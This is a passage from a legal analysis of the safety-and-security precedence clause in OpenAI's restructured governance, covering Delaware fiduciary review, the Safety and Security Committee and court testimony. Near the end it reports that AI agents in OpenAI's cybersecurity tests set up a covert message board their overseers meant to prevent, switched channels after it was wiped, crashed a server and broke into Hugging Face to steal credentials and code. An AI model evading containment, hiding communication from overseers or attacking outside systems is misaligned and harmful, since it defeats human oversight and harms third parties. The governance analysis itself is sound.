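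The framework can also change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a revision was under way. In May, OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California and European rules. According to Not For Private Gain, it is weaker and applies largely to models that OpenAI deploys externally. A judge asking what the certificate meant in October 2025 should look at the policy in force then. If the clause followed whatever policy was current, the Group could narrow its directors' duty by publishing a weaker policy, without the Foundation approval that any change to Article III requires.

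**Teenagers.** The safety clause appears to cover risks to teenagers, although paragraph 12 of the memorandum separately commits OpenAI to keep reducing "risks to teens and others" as it develops and deploys AI. A lawyer for the Group could argue that this promise would be unnecessary if the safety clause already covered teenagers, but by that reasoning the words "and others" would take risks to everybody out of safety. The two paragraphs can easily cover the same risk, because paragraph 8 governs what directors may consider and paragraph 12 promises that the company will do something. When Bonta announced the deal, he said that the "top priority is, and always will be, protecting our kids", according to Claims Journal. A remark to the press does not change a certificate, but it makes it hard to believe that he negotiated a safety clause that left children out.

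**OpenAI's own usage.** Nine days after the certificate took effect, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) described safety as "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones", which would cover almost anything. OpenAI's public policy agenda of June 2026 is more useful because it sorts topics under headings. It puts two topics under "Safety", the risks of frontier models and the safety of young people, and puts deepfakes, jobs and energy under a different heading, on resilience. A company's later publications are weak evidence of what a certificate means, and the Group would say that its policy staff were not interpreting Article III, but it would still find these publications awkward to explain in court.

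The OpenAI Charter cites "safety and security concerns" as a reason to publish less research. The danger in that passage is what others might do with OpenAI's work, and that danger can exist even if OpenAI releases no model.

### Three readings of the phrase

These sources support three main readings. They differ in how serious a risk must be and whether it must come from a model.

**The frontier-risk reading** limits the clause to severe harm from the most capable models, roughly the dangers covered by the Preparedness Framework. The best argument for it is that "safety and security" has a technical meaning in the AI industry. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI signed in 2025, has a "Safety and Security" chapter that applies only to the most advanced models and covers large-scale risks such as chemical and biological weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks.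 Investors and directors in this industry would know that usage. This reading also keeps the balancing duty in force for most of the business, as the certificate was plainly meant to do.

Limiting safety issues to risks that cross the thresholds fits the other evidence poorly. The SSC can halt a release that passes every threshold, so a release must be able to raise a safety issue without crossing one. The drafters also could have written "severe" or "catastrophic" but did not.

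**The committee reading** counts everything within the SSC's mandate as a safety or security issue, whether or not the committee has acted. It would have the committee and the Group's board apply the same standard to the same subjects. Otherwise, the SSC could judge a safeguard by the mission while the Group's directors weighed it against revenue, which is the conflict the clause exists to prevent.

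Defining safety and security by the SSC's mandate is circular, because the mandate is to oversee "safety and security" practices. The mandate adds only a limit to developing and deploying models, which the clause does not contain. The Foundation could also change the mandate by resolution, although it would have to give the attorney general advance notice of a material change.

**The any-harm reading** covers any risk of harm from OpenAI's products or conduct. The best argument for it is that "safety" and "security" have this meaning in ordinary English, and the certificate applies them to the whole enterprise. A customer hurt by a faulty product has a safety complaint even if no one else was hurt. This reading also suits a clause that OpenAI agreed to because two public officials were worried about the public.

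If every harm counted as a safety issue, directors would balance the interests of the people the company affects only when a decision could not harm them. The balancing duty would then rarely apply, since an illustrator who loses work has suffered harm, and so has a household whose electricity bill rises because of a data centre.

The better reading falls between the committee reading and the any-harm reading. An issue is one of safety or security if it involves a real risk that OpenAI's models or systems will cause people injury, including serious psychological injury, that someone will break into them, or that a model will escape. The number of victims matters to the decision but not to whether the clause applies. Lost jobs, copyright disputes and electricity prices fall under the balancing duty. This reading gives "safety" its ordinary meaning and gives effect to both parts of Article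 III. A Delaware judge might draw the line a little differently, but would probably not adopt either extreme.

### Security and national security

Safety mostly concerns harm that a system does, and security concerns people who attack the system. An AI agent that escapes from a test environment and steals passwords raises both issues, because it is a dangerous product and also an intruder. Directors do not need to classify such a case as one or the other, since the clause treats safety and security the same way.

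It matters whether "security" means the security of OpenAI's systems or the security of a country. Protecting model weights from foreign spies serves both. Selling the United States Army a supply-planning tool may strengthen the country but has little to do with the security of OpenAI's systems. The certificate refers to security issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", which most naturally means threats to the enterprise or from it.

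OpenAI often links national security with safety. Its policy agenda calls frontier safety "a national security and public safety issue", which is fair, since an AI-assisted attack on a power grid would be both. But that doesn't make every national security project a safety issue. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that the company looks at AI development from commercial, national and human perspectives. If national security did count, directors could consider only the human perspective, so a director who hoped to use the word "security" to favour military work could not rely on patriotic or financial reasons.

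### Seven hard cases

The table applies each reading to seven decisions. "Yes" means that the directors may consider only the mission.

| Decision | Frontier-risk reading | Committee reading | Any-harm reading | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with strong hacking ability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resuming tests after a containment failure | Only if the model is known to be dangerous enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |
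| Age checks that lose users | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Advertising in ChatGPT | No | Only if it affects the model's answers | Where it could harm users | Only for some rules about the advertisements |
| A Pentagon contract | Only for catastrophic uses | For the terms of deployment | Yes | For the terms of deployment, and sometimes the whole contract |
| Lobbying against a safety bill | No | No | Arguably | No |
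| The speed of training | Only near a danger level | Where it outruns safeguards | Yes | Where it outruns safeguards |

**Hacking ability.** In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Every reading of "safety or security issue" covers the decision to release such a model, and it should also cover the choice of who gets access first. Giving vetted security teams the strongest version before anyone else would be a safeguard. The price those teams paid would be an ordinary business matter, unless it was so high that hospitals could not afford the protection.

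**Resuming tests.** In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later, according to Not For Private Gain. The frontier-risk reading handles this case badly. OpenAI did not rate any model Critical for cybersecurity until September, so a lawyer could argue that no threshold had been crossed and that the restart was a scheduling decision. But an escape is evidence of what a model can do, and it may happen before anyone has finished rating the model. Security, in its ordinary sense, also includes guarding against escape. The directors should ask whether the repaired environment would hold. They may consider what the tests would teach them about the model's dangers, which is a reason to resume, but not what a late launch would cost stockholders.

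**Age checks.** Suppose a system for estimating users' ages would keep most under-18s away from sexual content and stop ChatGPT from discussing methods of suicide with them, but would drive away 4% of adult users. The frontier-risk reading leaves this to balancing, because no single conversation could kill thousands of people. That is the worst result in the table, because the check reduces the risk that a deployed model will injure a child, and OpenAI lists age assurance under "Safety" in its policy agenda. The directors may not consider lost subscriptions, but they may consider adults who would lose access to something useful or have to hand over identity documents, because those are harms to humanity. A badly designed check could therefore still fail under the clause.

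Whether to sell advertisements in ChatGPT is mainly a choice about revenue, since an annoying advertisement does not injure anyone. But some rules about advertising concern safety. If a drug company could pay to change what the model tells a sick person, the model's medical advice would be less safe. Gambling promotions aimed at people who had told the chatbot about an addiction would raise the same problem. OpenAI's policy agenda also supports limits on targeted advertising to minors in its passage on youth safety. The Group's directors can therefore balance all three interests when they decide whether to sell advertising, but must disregard profit when they write these safety rules.

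OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026. The deployment terms of a defence contract often raise safety issues, though a contract is not a safety issue just because the customer works in defence. Directors would need to know whether the customer could use the model to select targets, whether OpenAI's monitoring would work on a classified network and whether OpenAI could withdraw a model that malfunctioned. If no acceptable terms were available, the safety issue would decide the whole contract. The fee, the length of the contract and the effect on other government business are matters for balancing. The SSC should have examined the deployment terms because its mandate covers them, so Not For Private Gain's unanswered question about whether it did is fair.

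**Lobbying.** Suppose a bill would require every AI company to pay for outside testing before each major release, and the Group wants to fight it because of the cost. On the any-harm reading, this is arguably a safety issue, since defeating the bill could make the world less safe. But lobbying is neither a product nor a safeguard, and it falls outside the SSC's mandate. Even the campaigners who wanted a broader clause regretted that it did not explicitly extend to lobbying.

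Strangely, this means the directors could not consider cost when deciding whether to commission the tests, but could when deciding whether to oppose a law requiring them. In practice, the best limit is that if the Group opposes the bill on the grounds that the tests are useless, its directors are making a claim about safety, which they should have reached without considering cost.

**The speed of training.** Training speed depends on hiring, chips and electricity, so it is close to the centre of the business. If every decision that made training faster were a safety issue, little would remain for balancing. But OpenAI itself now links speed to safety. It wrote in 2026 that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress", and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes safeguards as guiding the pace of development. According to Constantin,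 the new monitoring adds about 20% overhead in computing power, so this safety measure directly reduces speed.

A decision to go faster should count as a safety issue if it means going without a safeguard. Starting a training run before the monitoring is ready raises a safety issue, but buying more chips does not raise one merely because training will finish sooner. The harder case is when a pause frees up computing power for other models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that after tests in August suggested Astra might have advanced cyber capabilities, its share of OpenAI's chips fell by about 59% in a week, while the allocation to other kinds of model rose by about 17%, offsetting most of the decline. Moving chips to a much weaker model is ordinary planning, but moving them to one likely to become nearly as dangerous would be part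 of the same safety issue.

### Who decides whether an issue is one of safety

The certificate does not specify who decides what counts as a safety or security issue. Tyler Whitmer, one of Not For Private Gain's lawyers, told 80,000 Hours that there is "at least an argument" that the SSC decides for itself what falls within its purview. The wording about "all actions and decisions" of its members supports that argument. But the members must act "in their capacities as such", so the committee could not bring subscription prices under the clause by passing a resolution about them.

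The committee's power is much less useful when it does not know there is something to decide. Its chair receives whatever the Group's board receives, including additional information related to safety and security, but this does not help if management treats a problem as routine engineering and never sends it to the board. In practice, then, employees, many of whom own shares, are the first to decide whether something is a safety issue.

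When an issue does reach the Group's board, the directors will have to decide whether it is a safety or security issue, and they should do so without considering profit. If they could count lost revenue in deciding whether age checks were a "safety issue", profit would influence a decision from which the clause excludes it. Their classification would not bind a court, because the meaning of the certificate is a question of law, which judges decide without deferring to the board. Judges give directors far more room on questions of fact and judgement, such as whether a particular model is dangerous.

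Directors who are unsure whether an issue concerns safety or security have good reason to treat it as if it does. If they are wrong, they will have considered only the mission when they should have balanced it against other interests. Balancing would usually have allowed the same decision, provided that they were informed about those interests. If they instead treat a safety or security issue as an ordinary one, they will have taken into account interests that the certificate forbids them to consider, and careful balancing does not cure that.

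### When a decision can be split

Some decisions that involve both commercial and safety questions can be split. Directors can set ChatGPT's subscription price by balancing profit against other interests, and its rules on self-harm by the mission, because either can change without affecting the other. A good general test is whether the directors can change the commercial part without changing the risk. If so, they may consider profit on that part. A release date that determines how much testing a model gets can't be split this way, so the directors must set it without considering profit.

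The word "issues" helps to exclude risks that everyone knows how to manage and that would be managed equally well under any of the options. This helps to answer an objection the Group could raise, that almost every large decision has some safety element. A $10 billion data centre needs fire exits, but nobody thinks the directors must therefore ignore cost when they choose its site. The fire exits would be a safety issue only if a cheaper design left them out.

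The board should also decide what safeguards the model needs, and how long they will take, before it sets a launch date. If it first sets the date by balancing and then asks which safeguards the engineers can finish in time, it has let profit limit the safety decision.

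## How a court would review a safety decision

In the invented release described earlier, six more weeks of work would cost the Group $900 million, and releasing now carries a 2% chance of serious misuse. This time the directors release the model at once, after a 30-slide presentation with three slides of revenue forecasts. Two months later, criminals use the model to shut down hospitals in several countries, and patients die. Victims sue the Group, large customers cancel their contracts, and a stockholder accuses the directors of breaking the precedence clause.

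### Getting past the board

Section 365(b) gives the patients' families no claim against the directors, so a stockholder would have to bring the case. Because the cancelled contracts and legal bills harmed the Group, the claim belongs to the Group, and its board would normally decide whether to pursue it. A stockholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit, must first explain in detail why the directors could not judge the claim fairly, or the court will dismiss the complaint before anyone testifies. The usual reason, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), is that the directors themselves face a "substantial likelihood of liability."

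The Group's certificate exempts directors from damages for carelessness, so a stockholder seeking damages must allege bad faith or disloyalty, not just that the directors underestimated the danger. The clause makes that possible, because the stockholder can claim that the directors knew they were forbidden to consider revenue and did so anyway.

The clause may also let stockholders with much smaller holdings sue. The 2% threshold in section 367 covers suits "to enforce the balancing requirement", but a stockholder relying on the clause would complain that the directors balanced when they should not have. On that reading, an employee with a few hundred shares could bring the case. The Group would reply that any dispute over how a board weighs profit against a mission is a balancing suit, whatever the plaintiff calls it. The statute's wording favours the stockholder, but no court has ruled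 on the point.

It is less clear that anyone would sue. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, knows of no reported Delaware suit to enforce a PBC's mission, and notes that startup investors rarely sue founders because they want the next founder to accept their money. Former employees may be more willing. Latsonas reports that some filed a brief in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, urging the judge to take seriously the constraints of its original nonprofit form. Any who kept their shares would be obvious plaintiffs.

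### Business judgment or breach of the certificate

Delaware law distinguishes the standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, which is the test a judge applies afterwards (Open Casebook, *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*). The clause plainly changes the standard of conduct but does not mention the standard of review.

The default test is the business judgment rule, under which judges presume that informed directors without a conflict of interest acted in good faith, and leave their decision alone. A 2026 case about a supermarket company shows how much the rule allows. Three directors suspended and then dismissed the chief executive, who had resisted the board's oversight and would not compromise with his sisters. The Delaware court ruled against him even though the directors had taken the sisters' concerns into account, writing that "directors can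 legitimately do that".

The business judgment rule protects directors' choices among things they are free to do. On safety, the certificate takes away their freedom to pursue stockholders' gain, so the rule would not protect a safety decision that the Group's board made for revenue. The closest precedents involve other binding rules. In *Sanders v. Wang* (1999), the directors of Computer Associates had given executives far more shares than a stockholder-approved plan allowed, and the Court of Chancery did not treat that as a business judgment. Morris James' *Kandell v. NIV* (2017) describes a suit against the directors of a currency broker that had broken a federal regulation. The claim survived a motion to dismiss because the law was clear and the board knew what the company was doing.

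A court would therefore probably review the hospital case in two parts. The judge would decide whether the directors counted stockholders' gain, which is a question of fact, without deferring to them. If they did not count it, the business judgment rule would fully protect their view of what benefits humanity, and the suit would fail. A judge is very unlikely to hold that a 2% risk was too high when sensible people could disagree about it.

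Even if the directors did count revenue, the stockholder must show that they knew they were breaking the rule. The word "solely" is clear, so a director who accepted that the release was a safety issue could hardly claim to have misunderstood the rule. A director whose lawyers had advised that the release date was a commercial question could claim confusion, and would probably escape damages even if the lawyers were wrong. The annual training in the California memorandum weakens that defence, because directors on both boards who have attended it will find it hard to say that nobody told them their duties.

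Directors might admit that they considered revenue but insist that they would have released the model anyway. That would not excuse the breach, since "solely" bars revenue from playing even a small part in the decision. If true, it would affect damages, because the hospitals would have suffered the same attack even if the directors had followed the clause.

### Whether section 365 rescues the directors

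The directors' lawyers would turn next to section 365(b), whose test is so lenient that they would win easily if it applied.

The statutory protection applies to a decision "implicating the balance requirement". Lawyers defending the decision would argue that every decision by a PBC's board implicates that requirement, and that the clause itself begins by referring to "the appropriate balance". They could add that a certificate cannot take away a protection the legislature granted.

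The argument that section 365(b) covers safety decisions goes too far. If it were right, a board could openly trade patients' lives for revenue and survive review because some sensible person might do the same, and the clause would have no effect in court. The section also deals with fiduciary duties, while a breach of the certificate is a separate wrong. A careful stockholder would ask for both an order, on the ground that the decision broke the certificate, and damages, on the ground that the directors acted in bad faith. The claim for an order is safer.

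Section 365(c) helps the directors less. It excuses only a failure to balance, and nobody in this case accuses them of that. Its protection for directors who own stock also covers only balancing decisions, so it seems not to apply to safety decisions, where owning shares gives a director a personal interest in what the charter clause excludes.

Business ties raise the same problem. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that a majority of board members had interests or commercial relationships that could affect their judgment. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July, both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. A customer may want a new model early for reasons unrelated to share value.

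If most of the directors had a conflict, a court would replace the business judgment rule with the entire fairness test, which requires directors to prove that their decision was fair. Judges developed that test for deals, where they can check the price. In the Meta case, Laster considered what would happen if directors owed duties to investors as owners of the whole economy. Courts would sometimes have to decide whether directors could prove that they "did not harm the economy as a whole", and he was sceptical of that. It would be even harder to decide whether a model release was fair to humanity, so a judge would have good reason to keep to the narrower question of what the directors considered.

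### Proving what the directors considered

Before suing, stockholders can ask to inspect the company's records under section 220 of Delaware's corporate statute. In a 2017 decision, the Delaware Court of Chancery referred to the courts' "repeated admonition" that plaintiffs should do so. The Group's relevant records are minutes and the papers that went to the board, including the three revenue slides.

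In the Boeing case, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn drew on company records in letting the main claim against the directors go ahead. A Boeing 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. The judge cited the absence of any mention of grounding the aircraft in minutes or agendas between November 2018 and March 2019. She also cited what Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, wrote to the directors after the second crash about "ongoing production operations", revenue and the company's reputation, and an e-mail one director sent him two weeks after that crash about another "reputational hit".

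A plaintiff would struggle to collect that file today. Delaware narrowed section 220 in 2025, so an inspection now normally covers formal records and not e-mails, unless the company lacks the formal records. A stockholder of the Group might therefore need private messages to survive a motion to dismiss, but be unable to get them until the court had denied the motion. However, the amended list of records includes contracts made under section 122(18), and the agreement between the Group and the Foundation on the SSC's powers may be one of them. That agreement is not public, but a stockholder with a proper purpose might be able to read it.

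Gaps in the records count against directors, because a judge may reasonably infer at that stage that "exculpatory information not reflected in the document production does not exist" (Boeing opinion, quoted by the law firm Weil, 2021). If the minutes recorded the vote on the release but no discussion of how it served the mission, a judge could infer that there was none. The inference is of little use against a board with good lawyers, who would make sure the minutes discussed the mission.

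A judge would look at how the meeting ran. After the second crash, Boeing director Arthur Collins gave his colleagues a useful model from Medtronic, a medical device company, where he had begun every board meeting with product safety, "before any discussion of financial performance". If the Group's directors had approved the safeguards and the date before they saw the revenue slides, the forecast could not have influenced them much. A slide that put the $900 million beside the option of delay would be very damaging, because it would present the choice as the trade-off that the clause forbids.

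If the case went to trial, the directors would have to explain their decision under oath. In the supermarket case, *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas*, the Delaware Court of Chancery considered nearly 500 exhibits and six live witnesses to establish why three directors had dismissed one man. The Group's board is larger and its decision more technical, so a trial could require more evidence.

Profit can also decide a release in a way that evidence about the directors would not reveal. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees. Weiss argues that outside directors will rarely match founders' knowledge of their own technology, so the Group's board has to depend on what management tells it about a model. If a vice president had cut the estimated risk from 6% to 2% to meet a launch date, and the directors had honestly relied on the figure, they would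 have considered only the mission, but profit would still have decided the release.

### The SSC's reasons and the overlapping boards

The SSC would have reviewed the model too, and the directors would cite its approval as evidence that safety alone decided the matter. The stockholder could not easily get the SSC's records, because it is a committee of the Foundation, which has no stockholders with inspection rights. The committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, which the public learned only because Kolter testified about it at the trial of Musk's suit in May 2026.

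Not For Private Gain proposes that the attorneys general require the committee to write down its reasons when it makes a decision. This would help because an attorney general could read them without waiting for a lawsuit. Reasons written before any harm are also much better evidence than testimony two years later, when every witness has an interest in recalling that they considered the mission.

The near-identical boards make the SSC's approval weaker evidence. When the same people clear a model for the Foundation and then vote on it for the Group, the first vote does not corroborate the second. Although Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, the California Attorney General secured him the right to attend every meeting of the Group's board, and the papers he receives would include revenue forecasts. He needs this access to do his job, but it exposes him to the same information that the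 directors must disregard.

The overlap helps the stockholder in another way. A director who heard the safety team's objections at the SSC cannot tell a court that the Group's board never knew of them. The overlap also raises the question of who advised each board. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. If the same lawyers drafted both sets of minutes, a judge might give less weight to matching reasons in them.

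### The duty to monitor

A stockholder who cannot prove a bad motive may be able to show that the directors did not pay attention. Directors of every Delaware corporation must make an honest attempt to oversee its central risks. Lawyers call suits over this duty *Caremark* claims, after a 1996 case. A plaintiff must show either that the board had no system for learning about the risk or that it knowingly ignored warnings.

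The leading modern case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), about Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products spread listeria and killed three people. Management had received reports of listeria in some plants, but the minutes reflected "no board-level discussion" of them, according to the American Agricultural Law Association's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*. The court reversed the dismissal of the suit. It held that boards have wide freedom to design their own oversight systems but must "make a good faith effort—i.e., try". In the Boeing case, the board had no formal safety reporting before April 2019, and the judge allowed claims that it had failed to set up a system and had ignored the first crash.

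The clause strengthens such a claim in two ways. Plaintiffs usually have to persuade a judge that the risk was central to the business, and here the certificate singles it out. The clause also weakens the common defence that deciding how much business risk to take is a board's job. The Court of Chancery relied partly on that reasoning in 2009 when it dismissed a stockholder claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored warnings about subprime mortgages. Under the clause, the Group's directors cannot justify a safety risk by its return.

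Mission precedence does not make bad faith easier to prove. The Group could point to the Safety and Security Committee, the Preparedness Framework and its Safety Advisory Group, which are far more than Blue Bell or Boeing had. A poor response to a warning is not bad faith. In a 2023 Delaware case about misconduct at McDonald's, the business judgment rule protected the board's handling of a chief executive it dismissed without cause. The directors had acted, even if a tougher board would have done more.

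In the hospital case the monitoring claim is weak for that reason. The directors received a warning, discussed it and released the model anyway, so the stockholder's complaint is really about their reasons for releasing it. A monitoring claim fits incidents like the Hugging Face break-in better. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its responders' findings of 27 June 2026 reached any director. The case would resemble Blue Bell's if the findings went no further than management, and would be closer to Boeing's if directors saw them and did nothing before the tests resumed in July.

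Monitoring claims can also reach people the clause does not cover. An earlier ruling in the McDonald's litigation held that officers owe a duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility. A head of safety who hid a failed test from the board could face such a claim.

### The suit from the other side

In the opposite case, the directors wait six weeks, the Group loses $900 million in sales, and a rival signs the Group's largest customers. An investor sues, claiming that the board gave up too much profit.

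This is a suit to enforce the balancing duty, so the 2% threshold applies, and the investor must also show that the directors could not fairly consider the claim. Section 365(b) and the clause's wording on liability then protect the directors. Most importantly, the certificate required them to ignore stockholders' returns, which is a complete answer to the accusation that they did so.

Weiss considers the fear that greedy stockholders will sue cautious directors "largely overstated" even for ordinary corporations, whose boards can defend most safety spending. He is right that the clause will rarely change who wins, but it does change what directors can safely write down. Without it, a board that recorded "we gave no weight to the $900 million" would invite the argument that it had not balanced the competing interests at all, and its lawyers would tell it to write something vaguer. With the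 clause, that sentence would help the board's defense more than any other in the minutes.

The protection is also easy for directors to use. To defend a delay, they need only produce their own minutes, whereas a stockholder who uses the clause to challenge a release has to prove what the directors were thinking from records the directors wrote. The clause is therefore more likely to protect a board that delays a release out of caution than to stop a board from releasing recklessly.

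The defence would not cover a disloyal director, and a court could still hold the clause invalid. Laster's opinion in the Meta case gives some support for the clause's validity. He rejected the idea that ordinary directors already owe duties to the whole economy, but wrote that Delaware's governance model is "flexible enough" for companies to achieve a result like the one the plaintiff wanted.

### Where the cases go and what a court could order

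Delaware law governs a stockholder's suit wherever it is filed. A stockholder would naturally file in the Court of Chancery, which decides cases without a jury. Disputes over the California memorandum go to the court in San Francisco, but a stockholder could not bring one there because stockholders are not parties to the memorandum.

The two courts would also judge different people, at least formally. Latsonas suggests that Delaware's attorney general could sue if OpenAI strayed from its duty to humanity. Not For Private Gain is more careful and more convincing. It notes that attorneys general mainly regulate nonprofits, not PBCs, and says they could step in if the Foundation's directors kept Group directors who undermined the mission, or if the SSC allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. After the hospital attack, Nicole Seligman might defend the release in Delaware as a Group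 director, and the SSC's approval of it in San Francisco as a Foundation director. Her testimony in one court could become evidence in the other.

Damages are a poor remedy for a breach of this duty. In a derivative suit the money goes to the company, so the Group's stockholders would benefit and the patients would get nothing. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra, about 1% of the $22.5 billion in costs that Boeing had estimated in 2020. If the attack had hurt the hospitals but not the Group, the Group would have had no loss to recover and would have kept the $900 million despite breaking its certificate.

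A court order would be more useful. OpenAI runs its main models on computers it controls, so a judge could require it to withdraw one. That would be impossible if anyone could download the model. The order might come too late, though, because outsiders usually learn of a safety dispute only after the release.

The most suitable remedy would be to order the board to decide again without considering stockholders' gain and to record its reasons. The judge would not have to say what benefits humanity, and the model could stay offline until the directors voted. A court in San Francisco could require the same of the SSC, and could first require separate lawyers for the Foundation.

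## Whether the clause has changed anything

People who follow OpenAI disagree about whether the precedence clause should affect what the Group does. Their disagreement is partly about law but mostly about who has power inside an AI company.

### Four expectations

Not For Private Gain called the clause the most important of the 20 concessions, largely because it limits what directors may consider. The campaigners saw the restructuring as a major loss for the public, and safety and security as the one narrow area where the nonprofit kept full control.

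For releases, the SSC's power to stop them seems to matter more than the clause. A veto works even if every director of the Group is thinking about the share price, and the committee's members would owe their duty to the mission with or without the clause. But the SSC is a handful of part-time directors who can act only on what reaches them. The clause also covers decisions that never get to the committee, such as whether to keep running a risky test.

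Weiss doubts that structures like OpenAI's achieve much. To succeed, he argues, they must change decisions that would otherwise neglect safety without driving away the money and talent that good AI research needs. He thinks the best-known versions struggle on both counts. Directors of ordinary companies already have wide discretion to spend on safety, so special duties add little. He thinks informal power is decisive. An investor, cloud provider or founder can control something the company cannot do without, and even directors who care only about the public may give way if the company would otherwise fail.

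Discretion allows a director to be careful but doesn't require it. The clause is aimed at directors who don't want to be careful, so Weiss's legal point doesn't really undermine it. His point about informal power is harder to answer, because the Group's directors may treat raising money as a means to the mission. The clause does at least change what a director can argue. An investor can still threaten to withhold funding, but a director who repeats the threat in a safety discussion has to explain why it matters to humanity. How much this helps depends on whether anyone else in the room objects.

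The third expectation comes from a *Harvard Law Review* article, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025). "Amoral drift" is the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's name for the way market pressure makes companies shed their social commitments. They were worried about shareholders and takeovers. The article is concerned instead with "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who hold equity and whom an AI company cannot replace. A share sale in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Altman once told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work. The article attributes the board's defeat in November 2023 to both groups wanting Altman back. It concludes that drift may be inevitable, and that organising OpenAI as a PBC would probably not have prevented it.

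The article predates the clause, but this does little to weaken its argument, since a new duty does not make employees any easier to replace. A stronger objection is that the 2023 revolt was about the chief executive's job, at a time when outside investors were considering valuing the company's equity at zero. A six-week delay to one model would not threaten employees' shares on that scale, so they would have much less reason to revolt over it. Drift could still happen quietly, depending on which risks employees choose to report. The article suggests paying staff in shares that depend on safety results, but notes the main objections, which are that somebody has to measure the results and that the harm may appear years after the shares have vested.

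Fried and Reiter have the opposite fear. They compare OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to leave the brand's social mission to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors. In July 2021 that board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company selling its ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee the right to sell there for ever. The directors had hurt the investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". (Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

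They count November 2023 as the second case and argue that the 2025 structure leaves the risk in place because investors still have almost no power over the directors. At Anthropic, a large enough majority of stockholders can remove the directors' counterparts.

Two cases are not many, and the second, Altman's dismissal, fits the new structure less well than Fried and Reiter suggest. The directors who dismissed him had no duty to investors, whereas the Group's directors have one on every subject except safety and security. Choosing a chief executive would not normally fall under that exception. Fried and Reiter would answer, correctly, that a duty to balance investors' interests against others sets no minimum for profit.

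Fried and Reiter do not expect another meltdown soon, because OpenAI presumably picked its new directors to behave differently from the old ones, rivals have caught up, and engineers can take a halted project elsewhere. They think the present directors may well be tempted to put profit or growth ahead of the mission, and that the attorneys general may lack the will, the means or the political weight to stop them. Their forecast for the next few years is therefore close to that of the sceptics they set out to correct.

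### Testimony in May 2026

The first evidence came from Elon Musk's suit against Altman and OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that the SSC had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" twice. He said the committee had also held up a model many other times by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

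The delay requests Kolter described are good evidence that the SSC is active, but much weaker evidence that the clause has changed anything, because the SSC belongs to the Foundation. The public does not know which models he meant, or when and why the SSC asked for the delays. The SSC's mandate dates from September 2024, so either request could have come before the clause existed.

The lack of resistance has several possible explanations. Directors who are barred from considering revenue have no proper ground for resisting a delay, so the clause may have worked as intended. The delays may also have been short and cheap. And at least three of the committee's four members in November 2025 also sat on the Group's board, which makes a confrontation between the committee and the board unlikely. Weiss's theory predicts trouble when a delay is expensive, so Kolter's testimony counts against it only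 if at least one of these delays was expensive. OpenAI could settle that by publishing how long each delay lasted.

A lawyer at the trial asked Taylor whether the Foundation had staff working on AI safety research. He indicated that it did not, and described the Group as "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety". He said the Foundation was a grantmaking organisation. This worried Not For Private Gain, because overseeing safety is the Foundation's most important remaining power over the business.

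Taylor's answer was accurate about who does the research. The Group employs the safety teams, and the clause places a duty about safety on the Group's own directors. But he chairs both boards, and his description of the Foundation's work left out its oversight role. Kolter confirmed that the Foundation had made its first full-time hires only a few months before the trial. The hires OpenAI had announced were for grantmaking and general operations. The SSC therefore seems to rely on the Group's staff to tell it what the Group is doing. If so, the committee has little means of finding out what management leaves out, which makes the directors' own duty more important.

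### The decisions before the Hugging Face break-in

Over a weekend in July 2026, about 700 AI agents from OpenAI's tests attacked Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on its servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. Not For Private Gain's review, which draws on OpenAI's technical report, gives dates for the decisions made before the attack.

- **12 May.** Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began exchanging messages on an improvised board. An OpenAI team noticed that month but did not understand what it meant.
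- **27 June.** OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test. They advised that stopping the test "was not required".
- **4 July.** The agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board.
- **7 July.** OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. By about then, the agents had found another way to communicate.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly. It had detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to its testing, according to KQED, a California public broadcaster.
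- **21 July.** OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

The advice of 27 June came from responders, who are employees. The clause binds directors, and nothing public shows that any director heard of the matter before the attack. If none did, the directors made no decision that put either profit or the mission first. The campaigners do not know whether anyone told the SSC about earlier failures to contain agents, although one OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

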